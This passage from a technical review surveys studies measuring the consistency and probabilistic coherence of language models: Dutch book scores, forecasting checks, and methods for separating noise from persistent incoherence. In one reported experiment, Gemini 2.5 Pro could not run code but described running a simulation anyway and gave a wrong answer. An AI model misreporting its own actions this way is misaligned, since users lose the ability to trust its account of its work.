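Another way to separate consistency from accuracy is to ask questions a model can't get wrong. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, then checked whether the model's belief stayed consistent as the context grew longer. This matters to anyone who reads a model's text as a record of its reasoning, because that reading assumes the model's beliefs develop along with the text.

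Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that the consistency of a model's beliefs and the consistency visible on the surface aren't necessarily linked.

A longer context can also give a model good reason to change its mind. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing to keep a belief, failing to update it, and failing to isolate it from irrelevant information.

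Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ask a model to produce something with a certain property and then ask the same model whether the result has it. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then answered no when asked whether the example had all of those attributes.

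The study used 12 tests on ten models, with 3,951 trials in all. Models accepted 94 percent of the single examples they had given of a concept, but only 80 percent of their lists of examples. When they had to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation, they later agreed that they had done so only 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance.

To see whether the results were repeatable, Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the trials five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for that trial. If each run were a fair coin toss, the average would be 69%. When the most common result was a rejection, the average was still 87.6%, so most rejections weren't accidents of a single run.

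Even a repeatable rejection isn't always a contradiction. A model that is asked to write an incomplete explanation may write a complete one by mistake and then correctly deny that it is incomplete. It failed to follow the instruction, but it doesn't necessarily hold conflicting beliefs.

A yes answer can be misleading too. In ten of the 12 tests, the model counts as consistent if it answers yes to the second question, so a model that always says yes would get a perfect score on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

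This tendency might help explain their most surprising result, which was that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes physicians had identified in medical conversations, even after adjustment for scores on medical exam questions. The link appeared only in comparisons between models. A single model didn't make more of these mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently. A model that readily approves its own work could do well on the consistency tests and still leave out a safety warning, but the study didn't test this explanation.

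### From BeliefBank to newer tests

*BeliefBank* (Kassner et al., 2021) already used minimal changes to repair contradictions. It stored a model's answers and used a solver to revise those that clashed most with the others, based on logical rules that people had to write by hand. A year later, Mitchell and colleagues replaced these rules with a program that detects whether one statement entails another.

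According to *LogiConBench*, the best models already score above 95 percent on existing benchmarks of logical consistency. In its hardest task, a model must find every consistent way to label a list of statements as true or false. For the three heights, that would mean finding the six consistent patterns out of eight. *LogiConBench* reports that the best of 14 models got 34 percent of these problems exactly right. The task measures whether a model can work out which answers are consistent, but a model that does this well could still contradict itself when it answers the questions one at a time.

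Lukas Berglund and colleagues described another early finding, the *reversal curse*, in an ICLR 2024 paper. Models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Failing to recall a name is a gap in learning, and a model contradicts itself only if it accepts one statement and denies the other. Lin and colleagues also asked for comparisons in both directions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave conflicting answers for at most two of the 190 pairs of recent figures. But those questions named both people, so the model didn't have to recall either name, and the result doesn't show that the reversal curse has disappeared.

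### False alarms

Some apparent contradictions come from the wording of the questions. In English, "yes" in reply to "Is an albatross not an organism?" can mean that it is one or that it isn't. Asking whether the statement "An albatross is not an organism" is true or false removes the ambiguity.

General statements cause similar trouble. Most people would say that birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that a penguin doesn't fly. They aren't contradicting themselves, because "birds fly" allows exceptions. An examiner who means "every bird flies" should include the word "every" in the question.

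In ordinary language, a conditional isn't always equivalent to its contrapositive. Suppose it rains on ten days in a month, lightly on nine of them and heavily on one. It is reasonable to say "If it rains tomorrow, it won't rain heavily", since that holds on nine rainy days out of ten. The contrapositive is "If it rains heavily tomorrow, it won't rain", which is absurd. In elementary logic, "if p then q" only means that p is false or q is true, which makes the two sentences equivalent. A model that accepts the first and rejects the second may therefore be using "if" in its ordinary sense, not contradicting itself. Statements of the form "every A is a B" are safer for testing contraposition.

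Other false alarms come from the programs that look for contradictions. An *entailment judge* is a model that classifies whether one statement implies or contradicts another. ConsistencyBench's method for repairing answers uses one. Even a low error rate matters when there are many pairs. Ten statements make 45 pairs, so if a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 2 percent of pairs, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 60 percent of consistent sets.

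A judge that compares only two statements at a time can also miss contradictions. Any two of the yes-sayer's answers about Ann, Bob and Cat can be true together, so even a perfect judge would find no contradiction in any pair.

A solver can check the whole set of answers, but only after they have been translated into logic. Salla and colleagues had the language model do the translation, and a manual check found about 93 percent of its translations accurate. If the errors are independent, about three in ten sets of five answers will contain a faulty translation. Their system treats a failed translation as "unknown", which can hide a real contradiction but does not create a false one. It is safer for an examiner who writes the questions to fix the logical form of each one in advance and accept only yes, no or "I don't know", because then no program has to interpret the answers.

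## Measuring incoherence among probabilities

An agent's probabilities can be slightly or badly incoherent. Credences of 0.7 in each of the three statements about Ann, Bob and Cat add up to 2.1, just above the coherent maximum of 2, while credences of 0.95 add up to 2.85. An examiner can measure how incoherent the agent is by working out how much money a bettor could take from it without risk.

### De Finetti's theorem

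Suppose the agent treats its credences as fair prices. If its credence in a statement is 0.7, it will buy or sell, for 0.70, a bet that returns 1 if the statement is true. A bettor can then sell the agent one bet on each of the three statements, for a total of 2.10. At most two of the statements are true, so the agent gets back at most 2. It loses at least 0.10 whatever the heights are, so the three bets form a Dutch book.

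The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti generalised this in 1937. For a finite list of propositions, an agent's credences are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Kemeny and Lehman with separate 1955 proofs that no Dutch book can be made against coherent credences.

Coherent credences are safe because they come from some assignment of probabilities to the possible worlds. By those probabilities, every bet at the agent's prices has an expected profit of zero, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that made money in every world would have a positive expected profit, so there can't be one.

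The other half of the theorem is more useful to an examiner. If no Dutch book exists, the agent has broken none of the rules of probability. As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, no further test of the same answers could then show that they are incoherent. An examiner who instead checks the rules one at a time, such as the rule that credences in p and "not p" add up to 1, may overlook one that the agent breaks.

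### From a sure loss to a score

A bettor who can make a sure profit of 0.10 can make 100 by multiplying every bet by 1,000. To get a meaningful number, the examiner has to limit the total stake, for instance to 1. The score is then the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

$$L(p) = \max_{b} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_i b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's credence in proposition $i$, and $b_i$ is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if proposition $i$ is true in world $j$ and 0 if it is false. The sum is the bettor's profit in world $j$, the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst world, and the maximum is the highest such minimum that any set of bets achieves. This maximization is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve quickly. In the heights example, the bettor stakes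 a third on each statement and makes 0.10/3, or about 0.033.

The score is also the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single credence. Lowering each 0.7 by 0.033, to two thirds, would make the agent coherent.

To see why the two numbers are equal, suppose first that some coherent credences lie within 0.033 of the agent's. Under those credences, bets at the matching prices have an expected profit of zero. The agent's prices are at most 0.033 better for the bettor, so bets with a total stake of 1 have an expected profit of at most 0.033. A guaranteed profit can't be higher than the expected profit, so it is also at most 0.033.

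For the other direction, imagine a game in which a bettor chooses bets and an opponent chooses probabilities for the possible worlds. If the opponent went first, the bettor would put the whole stake on the proposition whose probability differed most from the agent's price, and would expect to earn that difference. The opponent would therefore choose the coherent credences nearest to the agent's prices, to make the largest difference as small as possible. The minimax theorem shows that the bettor can do just as well when going first, by spreading the stake over several bets. Those bets earn at least this smallest difference whatever probabilities the opponent chooses, so the profit is guaranteed.

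Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. Let $z$ be that return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's previous 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that $z$ would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third without overlapping, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

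The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. If $z$ is between −1 and 1, one of the narrow bets pays a third, which is what the bettor owes on the wide one. If $z$ is anywhere else, all three bets pay nothing. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by the same amount would make them coherent.

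### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 cases, two stocks on each of 50 trading days in late 2025. They divided the possible values of $z$ into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Each combination of one, two or three ranges is an event, which gives 14 events. The models saw the previous 60 returns but not the stock's name, and answered each question in a separate session.

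OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.01 in only six of the 100 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994, nearly a hundred times as much. In a typical case, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

Accuracy, measured by the *Brier score*, varied much less. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The models' scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

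The range is narrow partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If $z$ followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, which is near the middle of the models' range. The models had little room to do better than that. Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

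An examiner can calculate the profit before anyone knows what happens. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008.

Incoherence rose when the researchers added joint events for two stocks, such as both falling sharply on the same day. The average profit increased by 0.0024, but some increase was likely because a bettor with more events to bet on can never do worse. So they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were connected. In the more connected sets, the joint events together made up one of the single events. Incoherence was higher in these sets by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days of the same stock. But the answers for each connected set must also satisfy one more equation, so even a model with small random errors in its answers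 would score worse on it.

The irrelevant remarks that could raise incoherence tenfold came from the imaginary person requesting the forecast. In one remark, the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. In others, they mentioned feeling optimistic or having a phone battery at 70 percent. A remark like the first may pull every answer towards 70 percent, both for an event and for its opposite. If two credences of 0.5 both rise to 0.6, they add up to 1.2, which gives the bettor a sure profit of 0.1 per unit staked.

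Relevant information had mixed effects. Incoherence fell when the prompt stated how often past returns were in each range, but rose when the prompt told the model to count them itself, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding alone would produce. With all the questions together, the model could calculate ten of the answers by adding together answers to the other four.

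### Incoherence that repetition doesn't remove

Random variation between sessions explains little of the conflict among GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Andrews and Sarkar ran every question five times at a temperature of 1, and 95 percent of the answers were identical to four decimal places in all five runs. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book can't increase the profit, and here it reduced the profit only modestly. Like the yes-sayer, the model mostly gave stable answers that were inconsistent with one another.

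GPT-OSS-120B's answers were stable only when the prompt stayed the same, and even a remark about a phone battery could change them. The result also covers only this model, which Andrews and Sarkar chose for most of their experiments because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. They ran the other 14 models only once, so it is unclear how much of Mistral's much larger incoherence comes from noise.

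In an earlier study, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found something similar while looking for ways to detect errors in models when no human knows the right answer. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't affect who is winning, as long as castling is impossible. But in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

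They then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts and checked them against four rules. The table gives the share of tests with a "strong" violation, one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (a world record can't get worse) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
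| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found when they reworded questions.

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). The scoring may exaggerate the contrast with the other rules. Fluri and colleagues scored violations of Bayes' rule by taking the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to score 0.2. To reach the same score, the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 0.2 more or less than 1.

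### Ten rules for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations of different rules in the same unit. Their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee in an imaginary market whose opening prices are the model's forecasts. They applied it to ten rules, including several about "and", "or" and conditional probability, and counted a violation when the score reached 0.01. A model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite scores roughly that much.

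By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke the rule about opposites in 58 percent of pairs built from questions on forecasting sites. It gave different forecasts for reworded questions in 56 percent of pairs.

Paleka and colleagues also asked whether coherence predicts accuracy. Across the models they tested, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. The correlation varied widely by rule. For the rule about conditional probability, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. For the rule about opposites, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that obeyed this rule better were, if anything, less accurate.

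Paleka and colleagues tested a small number of models, and they note that better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to fit some of the rules, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

A forecaster can also satisfy many rules without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the tests for opposites and rewordings. It passes seven of the ten rules in total. It fails both rules about products of conditional probabilities, which correlated most strongly with accuracy under the trading measure, and a rule that splits "A or B" into "A" and "B but not A". On Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events, this forecaster would give each of the four ranges a probability of 0.5. These should add up to 1 but would add up to 2, so its score would be 0.25, worse than any of the 15 models.

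### One conversation or many

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares how several models answer related questions about future events in separate conversations and in a single one. Of its 30 sets of questions, ten ask about an event and its opposite, ten reword a question, and ten vary a threshold, such as how far a share price will fall.

In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 percent chance that someone else would. It also gave an 80 percent chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90 percent chance that they would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. For almost every combination of model and question type, more than half of the sets of related answers contained a conflict.

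In a single conversation, the figure fell to 10 percent of the 30 sets for Gemini and to one set for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of credences that they use in every conversation. The results for GPT-OSS-120B fit that conclusion. Their count is less informative about how serious the problem is, because they treated any difference as a violation, on the grounds that the bettor can always raise the stakes. At their temperature of 0.7, some answers would have differed even if they had repeated the same question.

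Their other experiments tested whether a model could update its credences correctly when all the information was in the prompt. The models had to identify an invented protein from measurements, given exact probabilities for every result. In one case, the correct probability of one protein after the first measurement was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, but it described running a simulation anyway and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was 0.261. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it answered 0.266. Some incoherence within a conversation may therefore come from a calculation the model couldn't carry out.

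### What a score depends on

A score depends on the set of questions asked, and adding questions never lowers it. It also depends on how many bets the bettor needs. If an agent's credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1.1, the bettor needs two bets and makes 0.05 per unit staked. In the heights example, the total is also 0.1 too high, but the bettor must spread the stake over three bets and makes only 0.033 per unit.

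The choice of measure can change which agent looks more incoherent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines incoherence as the loss between an agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones, and allows many ways to calculate it. The table applies two measures to an agent's credences in an event and its opposite. Andrews and Sarkar's measure limits the total stake, while Paleka and colleagues' measure is more sensitive when credences are near 0 or 1.

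| Event | Opposite | Andrews and Sarkar | Paleka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.115 | 0.079 |

The second and third rows tie on one measure, but the third is almost six times as bad on the other. The last row is a pair of answers that Gemini gave Filbry and colleagues about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A simple count of violations would be the same for all four rows.

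A bettor can also spread bets over time. Suppose an agent's credence in an event is 0.6 today, but it expects its credence to average 0.5 after seeing some evidence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if there is a limit on what the bettor can lose, the largest sure loss is $D/(1+D)$ of the initial wealth, where $D$ measures the gap between the two credences. Here $D$ is 0.1 and the loss is about 9 percent.

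Rounding matters most for models that are nearly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. If a coherent model rounded its answers to whole percentages, each could be off by up to 0.005, and the profit could be as high as 0.005. That is more than twice the average for GPT-OSS-120B, so a score that low would be weak evidence of incoherence if the answers were whole percentages.

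The format of the question can matter far more. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a commercial model called Jev that gave one question a probability of 0.22. When the question offered a choice between yes and no, the model gave yes a probability of 0.01. An examiner should use one format throughout, unless the aim is to test the format's effect. Andrews similarly advises that a role assigned in the prompt, such as weather forecaster, should stay the same for the whole set. But he counts conflicts between rewordings as genuine violations, because the event is the same.

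### Certain, coherent and wrong

The forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent has an incoherence score of zero. The forecaster's credences are all 0 or 1, and they match one possible world exactly. In that world, every bet pays exactly what it costs, so no set of bets can make a profit in every world.

Such a forecaster's score on this test does not get worse when its forecasts are wrong. If the forecaster were certain of one of Andrews and Sarkar's four ranges and the return fell in another, it would be completely wrong about eight of the 14 events. Its Brier score would be 8/14, or about 0.57, compared with 0.2157 for the least accurate of the 15 models.

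Some real models resemble this forecaster. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen reasoning model two-step questions and also the second step alone, with the answer to the first supplied. The second step alone is easier, so a coherent model should be at least as confident about it as about the whole question. The model's stated confidence broke this rule for only 4.9 percent of questions, largely because it was nearly always close to 1. Its confidence broke the rule for 31 percent of questions when measured by how many of 16 runs gave the same answer, although some of that may be noise because there were so few runs.

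In a different test, the model often gave several different answers to the same question and was almost certain of each. Its stated confidences in the different answers should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. If Matta and colleagues had tested only the two-step questions, the model would have looked much better.

Incoherence is also a poor guide to *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Kato gives a counterexample about the weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always knows which. It correctly gives rain a probability of 1 or 0 each day, but always gives dry weather a probability of 0.5. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, but on any given day the two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

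The averages over many days do have to be consistent with each other, and here they add up to 1. An examiner can use this to detect poor calibration without knowing any outcomes. Kato cites an audit in which Jev judged three mutually exclusive labels one at a time and gave them probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Since at most one of the labels can be correct, Jev must be miscalibrated on at least one of them.

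### An agent that never bets

The risk of losing money is a weak reason to call incoherence irrational. A language model has no money to lose, and any agent can avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an incoherent agent might profit, because reversing all the bets in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain.

Frank Ramsey, who introduced the Dutch book argument in the 1920s, seems to have had a different reason, which is that an incoherent agent's choices would depend on how someone described the options. In the stock example, the model values a bet on the wide range at 0.8167, but at 0.7833 if the bettor sells it as two narrower bets. On this reading, the Dutch book only illustrates the conflict. Christensen argues similarly in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is a defect much like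 believing P and denying "P or Q".

This reply still assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts, which isn't always true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might accept either of two two-dollar bets on its own, but sensibly refuse to take both and risk having to walk home.

Whether incoherence is irrational matters less when the aim is to measure it. Andrews and Sarkar use the profits they report only to express how incoherent the answers are, and don't suggest that anyone could earn them. The guaranteed profit equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent credences, so the examiner can measure incoherence without imagining a bettor. For the three stock forecasts to be coherent, at least one of them has to change by 0.0111 or more, whether or not the model would bet on them.

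## Telling unstable answers from incoherent beliefs

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.30 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.28 that it will both rain and blow hard. These credences are coherent, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. But each time the forecaster reports a credence, the report is off by a random amount from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an examiner asks for each credence once, the forecaster will rate rain with wind as more likely than rain about 39 percent of the time.

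The difference between the two reports averages 0.02, and its standard deviation is $0.05\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.071. The chance that noise reverses the order is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.02}{0.071}\right) \approx 0.39,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If the examiner averages 25 reports of each credence, the noise in each average is only 0.01, and the chance of a reversal falls to 8 percent. A second forecaster always reports 0.30 for rain and 0.34 for rain with wind. It contradicts itself in every run, and averaging never helps.

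The first forecaster is unstable, while the second has *persistent incoherence*, a conflict that remains after averaging has removed the noise. You can't tell them apart from one pair of answers. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) use this kind of noise to explain why people sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A.

### How much noise to expect

Noise causes even more apparent violations when a rule requires an exact total. If the first forecaster reports its credences in rain and no rain, they will almost never add up to exactly 1, and the total will be off by 0.056 on average.

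The same happens when an examiner estimates credences by counting yeses. Suppose a model says yes half the time to p and half the time to "not p", and the examiner asks each question ten times in fresh sessions. The two shares of yeses add up to exactly 1 only 18 percent of the time. As Kotawala (2026) points out in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, frequencies from a limited number of runs are generally incoherent even if the model's long-run frequencies are coherent.

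In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models repeatedly estimated the chance that cancer drug trials would be completed. For every model, the median standard deviation between runs was about 2 percentage points. With that much noise, the first forecaster would still reverse the order of its two credences 24 percent of the time.

Large jumps may not show up in the median. DeepSeek gave the same forecast in all six runs for 43 percent of the trials, but for 21 percent it jumped between 0 and 100. Noise also depends on the credence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated judgments varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least near the ends.

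One way to allow for noise is to ignore small conflicts. Paleka and colleagues proposed a version of their test that does this. For credences $p$ in an event and $q$ in its opposite, it counts a violation only if

$$\frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)+0.001}} > 0.129.$$

The threshold comes from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often the event happened. If its simulations were accurate, it would fail the test about 1 percent of the time. A forecaster that answers 0.50 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes.

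But if a forecaster gives those two answers in every run, noise can't explain the conflict. Paleka and colleagues used the same noise allowance for every model and left measuring each model's own noise to future work.

### Splitting the gap

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measures the noise and subtracts it. In one of his questions, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful (right 85 percent of the time) or careless (right 55 percent of the time). The model sees their track records but isn't told which sources are careful.

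In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together:

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The Gazette is careful with probability 0.258, in which case the plant closes with probability 0.114. Otherwise the probability of closure is 0.374. The total, 0.307, is the correct answer to the direct question. In general, if $z$ stands for the possible states of the hidden fact, a model's answers about the parts imply

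$$D = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z),$$

and a coherent model's direct answer $P(X)$ equals $D$. Potash measures the gap between them in log-odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model's answers about the parts of a question implied a probability of 0.307 and its direct answer were 0.40, the gap would be 0.41.

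Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". He treats the gap on question $i$ in wording $k$ as the sum of a persistent conflict and noise:

$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}.$$

If $s_i^2$ is the sample variance of the three gaps on question $i$, and $\bar r_i$ is their mean, then over $n$ questions

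$$\text{noise}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2, \qquad \text{persistent}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\text{noise}^2}{3}.$$

If the second result is negative, he sets it to zero. The subtraction is needed because averaging three gaps still leaves a third of the noise variance in the average. Without it, a coherent model with noise of 0.5 would appear to have a persistent gap of about 0.29.

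Here are two invented cases with gaps of the same average size:

| Gaps in three wordings | Average size | Mean | Variance | Persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.5, −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In the first case, the direct answer is sometimes above what the parts imply and sometimes below, and the gaps cancel out. In the second, it is too high in every wording. The persistent part is $\sqrt{0.16 - 0.01/3}$, or about 0.40.

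Three wordings say little about a single question, though. The 95 percent interval for the mean gap runs from about −1.4 to 1.4 in the first case and from 0.15 to 0.65 in the second. Potash therefore pools many questions. (The calculation resembles the division of a model's errors into bias and variance, but it compares the model's answers with each other and not with the truth.)

### Seven models

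Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows the models' gaps in log-odds. The mean gap comes from 90 sets of records in a single wording, and the other two columns come from 83 cases in all three wordings.

| Model | Mean gap | Noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
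| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent part is more than twice as large. Averaging over wordings would remove most of GLM's incoherence and leave much of Gemini's. But their intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

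DeepSeek had the second-lowest noise. About 44 percent of the variance in its gaps was persistent, the largest share of any model, compared with about 4 percent for GLM. It got most questions almost exactly right and was consistently off on a few.

The persistent conflicts mostly varied from question to question. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers about the parts implied, and Gemini's tended to be lower, but both tendencies were small. Applying the same correction to all of a model's answers would therefore achieve little.

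The models passed simpler checks. Their probabilities for the possible states of the hidden fact typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so testing only that rule would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Gaps were also close to zero on most questions that stated every probability and required only a calculation. Gaps were largest, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, on questions where the evidence was verbal ("usually", "most sources are careful") and the claim had several connected parts.

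Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had the smallest mean gaps and used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The gap was no larger or smaller for the wording that led to more reasoning.

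Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But the size of the gap doesn't show which estimate is worse. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the estimate from the parts was better 64 percent of the time for Gemini but 28 percent for Haiku.

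### What three similar wordings can miss

Potash's intervals are wide because the split is based on only 83 cases. The estimate of Opus's persistent part is 0.00, but the data are also compatible with 0.14, which is larger than the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, with GLM and DeepSeek at high, Grok at low and the others at medium.

The three wordings were also very similar. If a feature they share, such as the order of the records, distorts the answers, the distortion will count as persistent incoherence even if changing the order would remove it. Because Potash asked each wording only once, his noise figure combines the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs.

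The split also assumes that noise averages out in log-odds, which it may not if answers vary a lot. Suppose a model's direct answer is 0.1 in half of its runs and 0.5 in the other half, and its parts always imply 0.3. The direct answers average 0.3, which matches the parts. In log-odds, however, they average −1.10, compared with −0.85 for the parts. This creates a persistent gap of −0.25, nearly as large as Gemini's. An examiner can check for this by repeating the calculation with plain probabilities.

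### Simulating a coherent model

Another approach is to work out how large a gap noise alone could produce. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of areas in Cook County, Illinois, using a separate session for each area and averaging three runs. The US census divides the county into tracts and each tract into block groups, so the populations of the block groups must add up to the tract's. Across 30 tracts, the median gap between the estimate for a tract and the total for its block groups was 12.0 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6 percent for Grok 4.7.

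They then simulated a coherent version of each model 1,000 times by adjusting its average answers to add up exactly and putting back random variation of the size they had observed between runs. They measured the gap each time. Noise alone typically produced a gap of 4.8 to 6.4 percent, depending on how they modelled it, and no simulation reached the actual gap. Single runs would have been less conclusive, because noise alone produced gaps of 8 to 11 percent in simulations of single runs.

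More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol more stable but no more coherent. As its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, the typical difference between two runs on the same tract fell from 12.0 to 10.0 to 8.5 percent, while the gap between tracts and block groups rose from 12.0 to 12.6 to 13.4 percent.

Shah and colleagues trace the gap to a tendency to pull each estimate towards a typical size. Suppose a model puts every block group near 1,200 people and every tract near 4,000. The block groups will then add up to about 2,400 in a tract that has two of them and about 6,000 in a tract that has five, and neither total matches the tract estimate. Simple statistical formulas that estimated one area at a time made the same kind of error.

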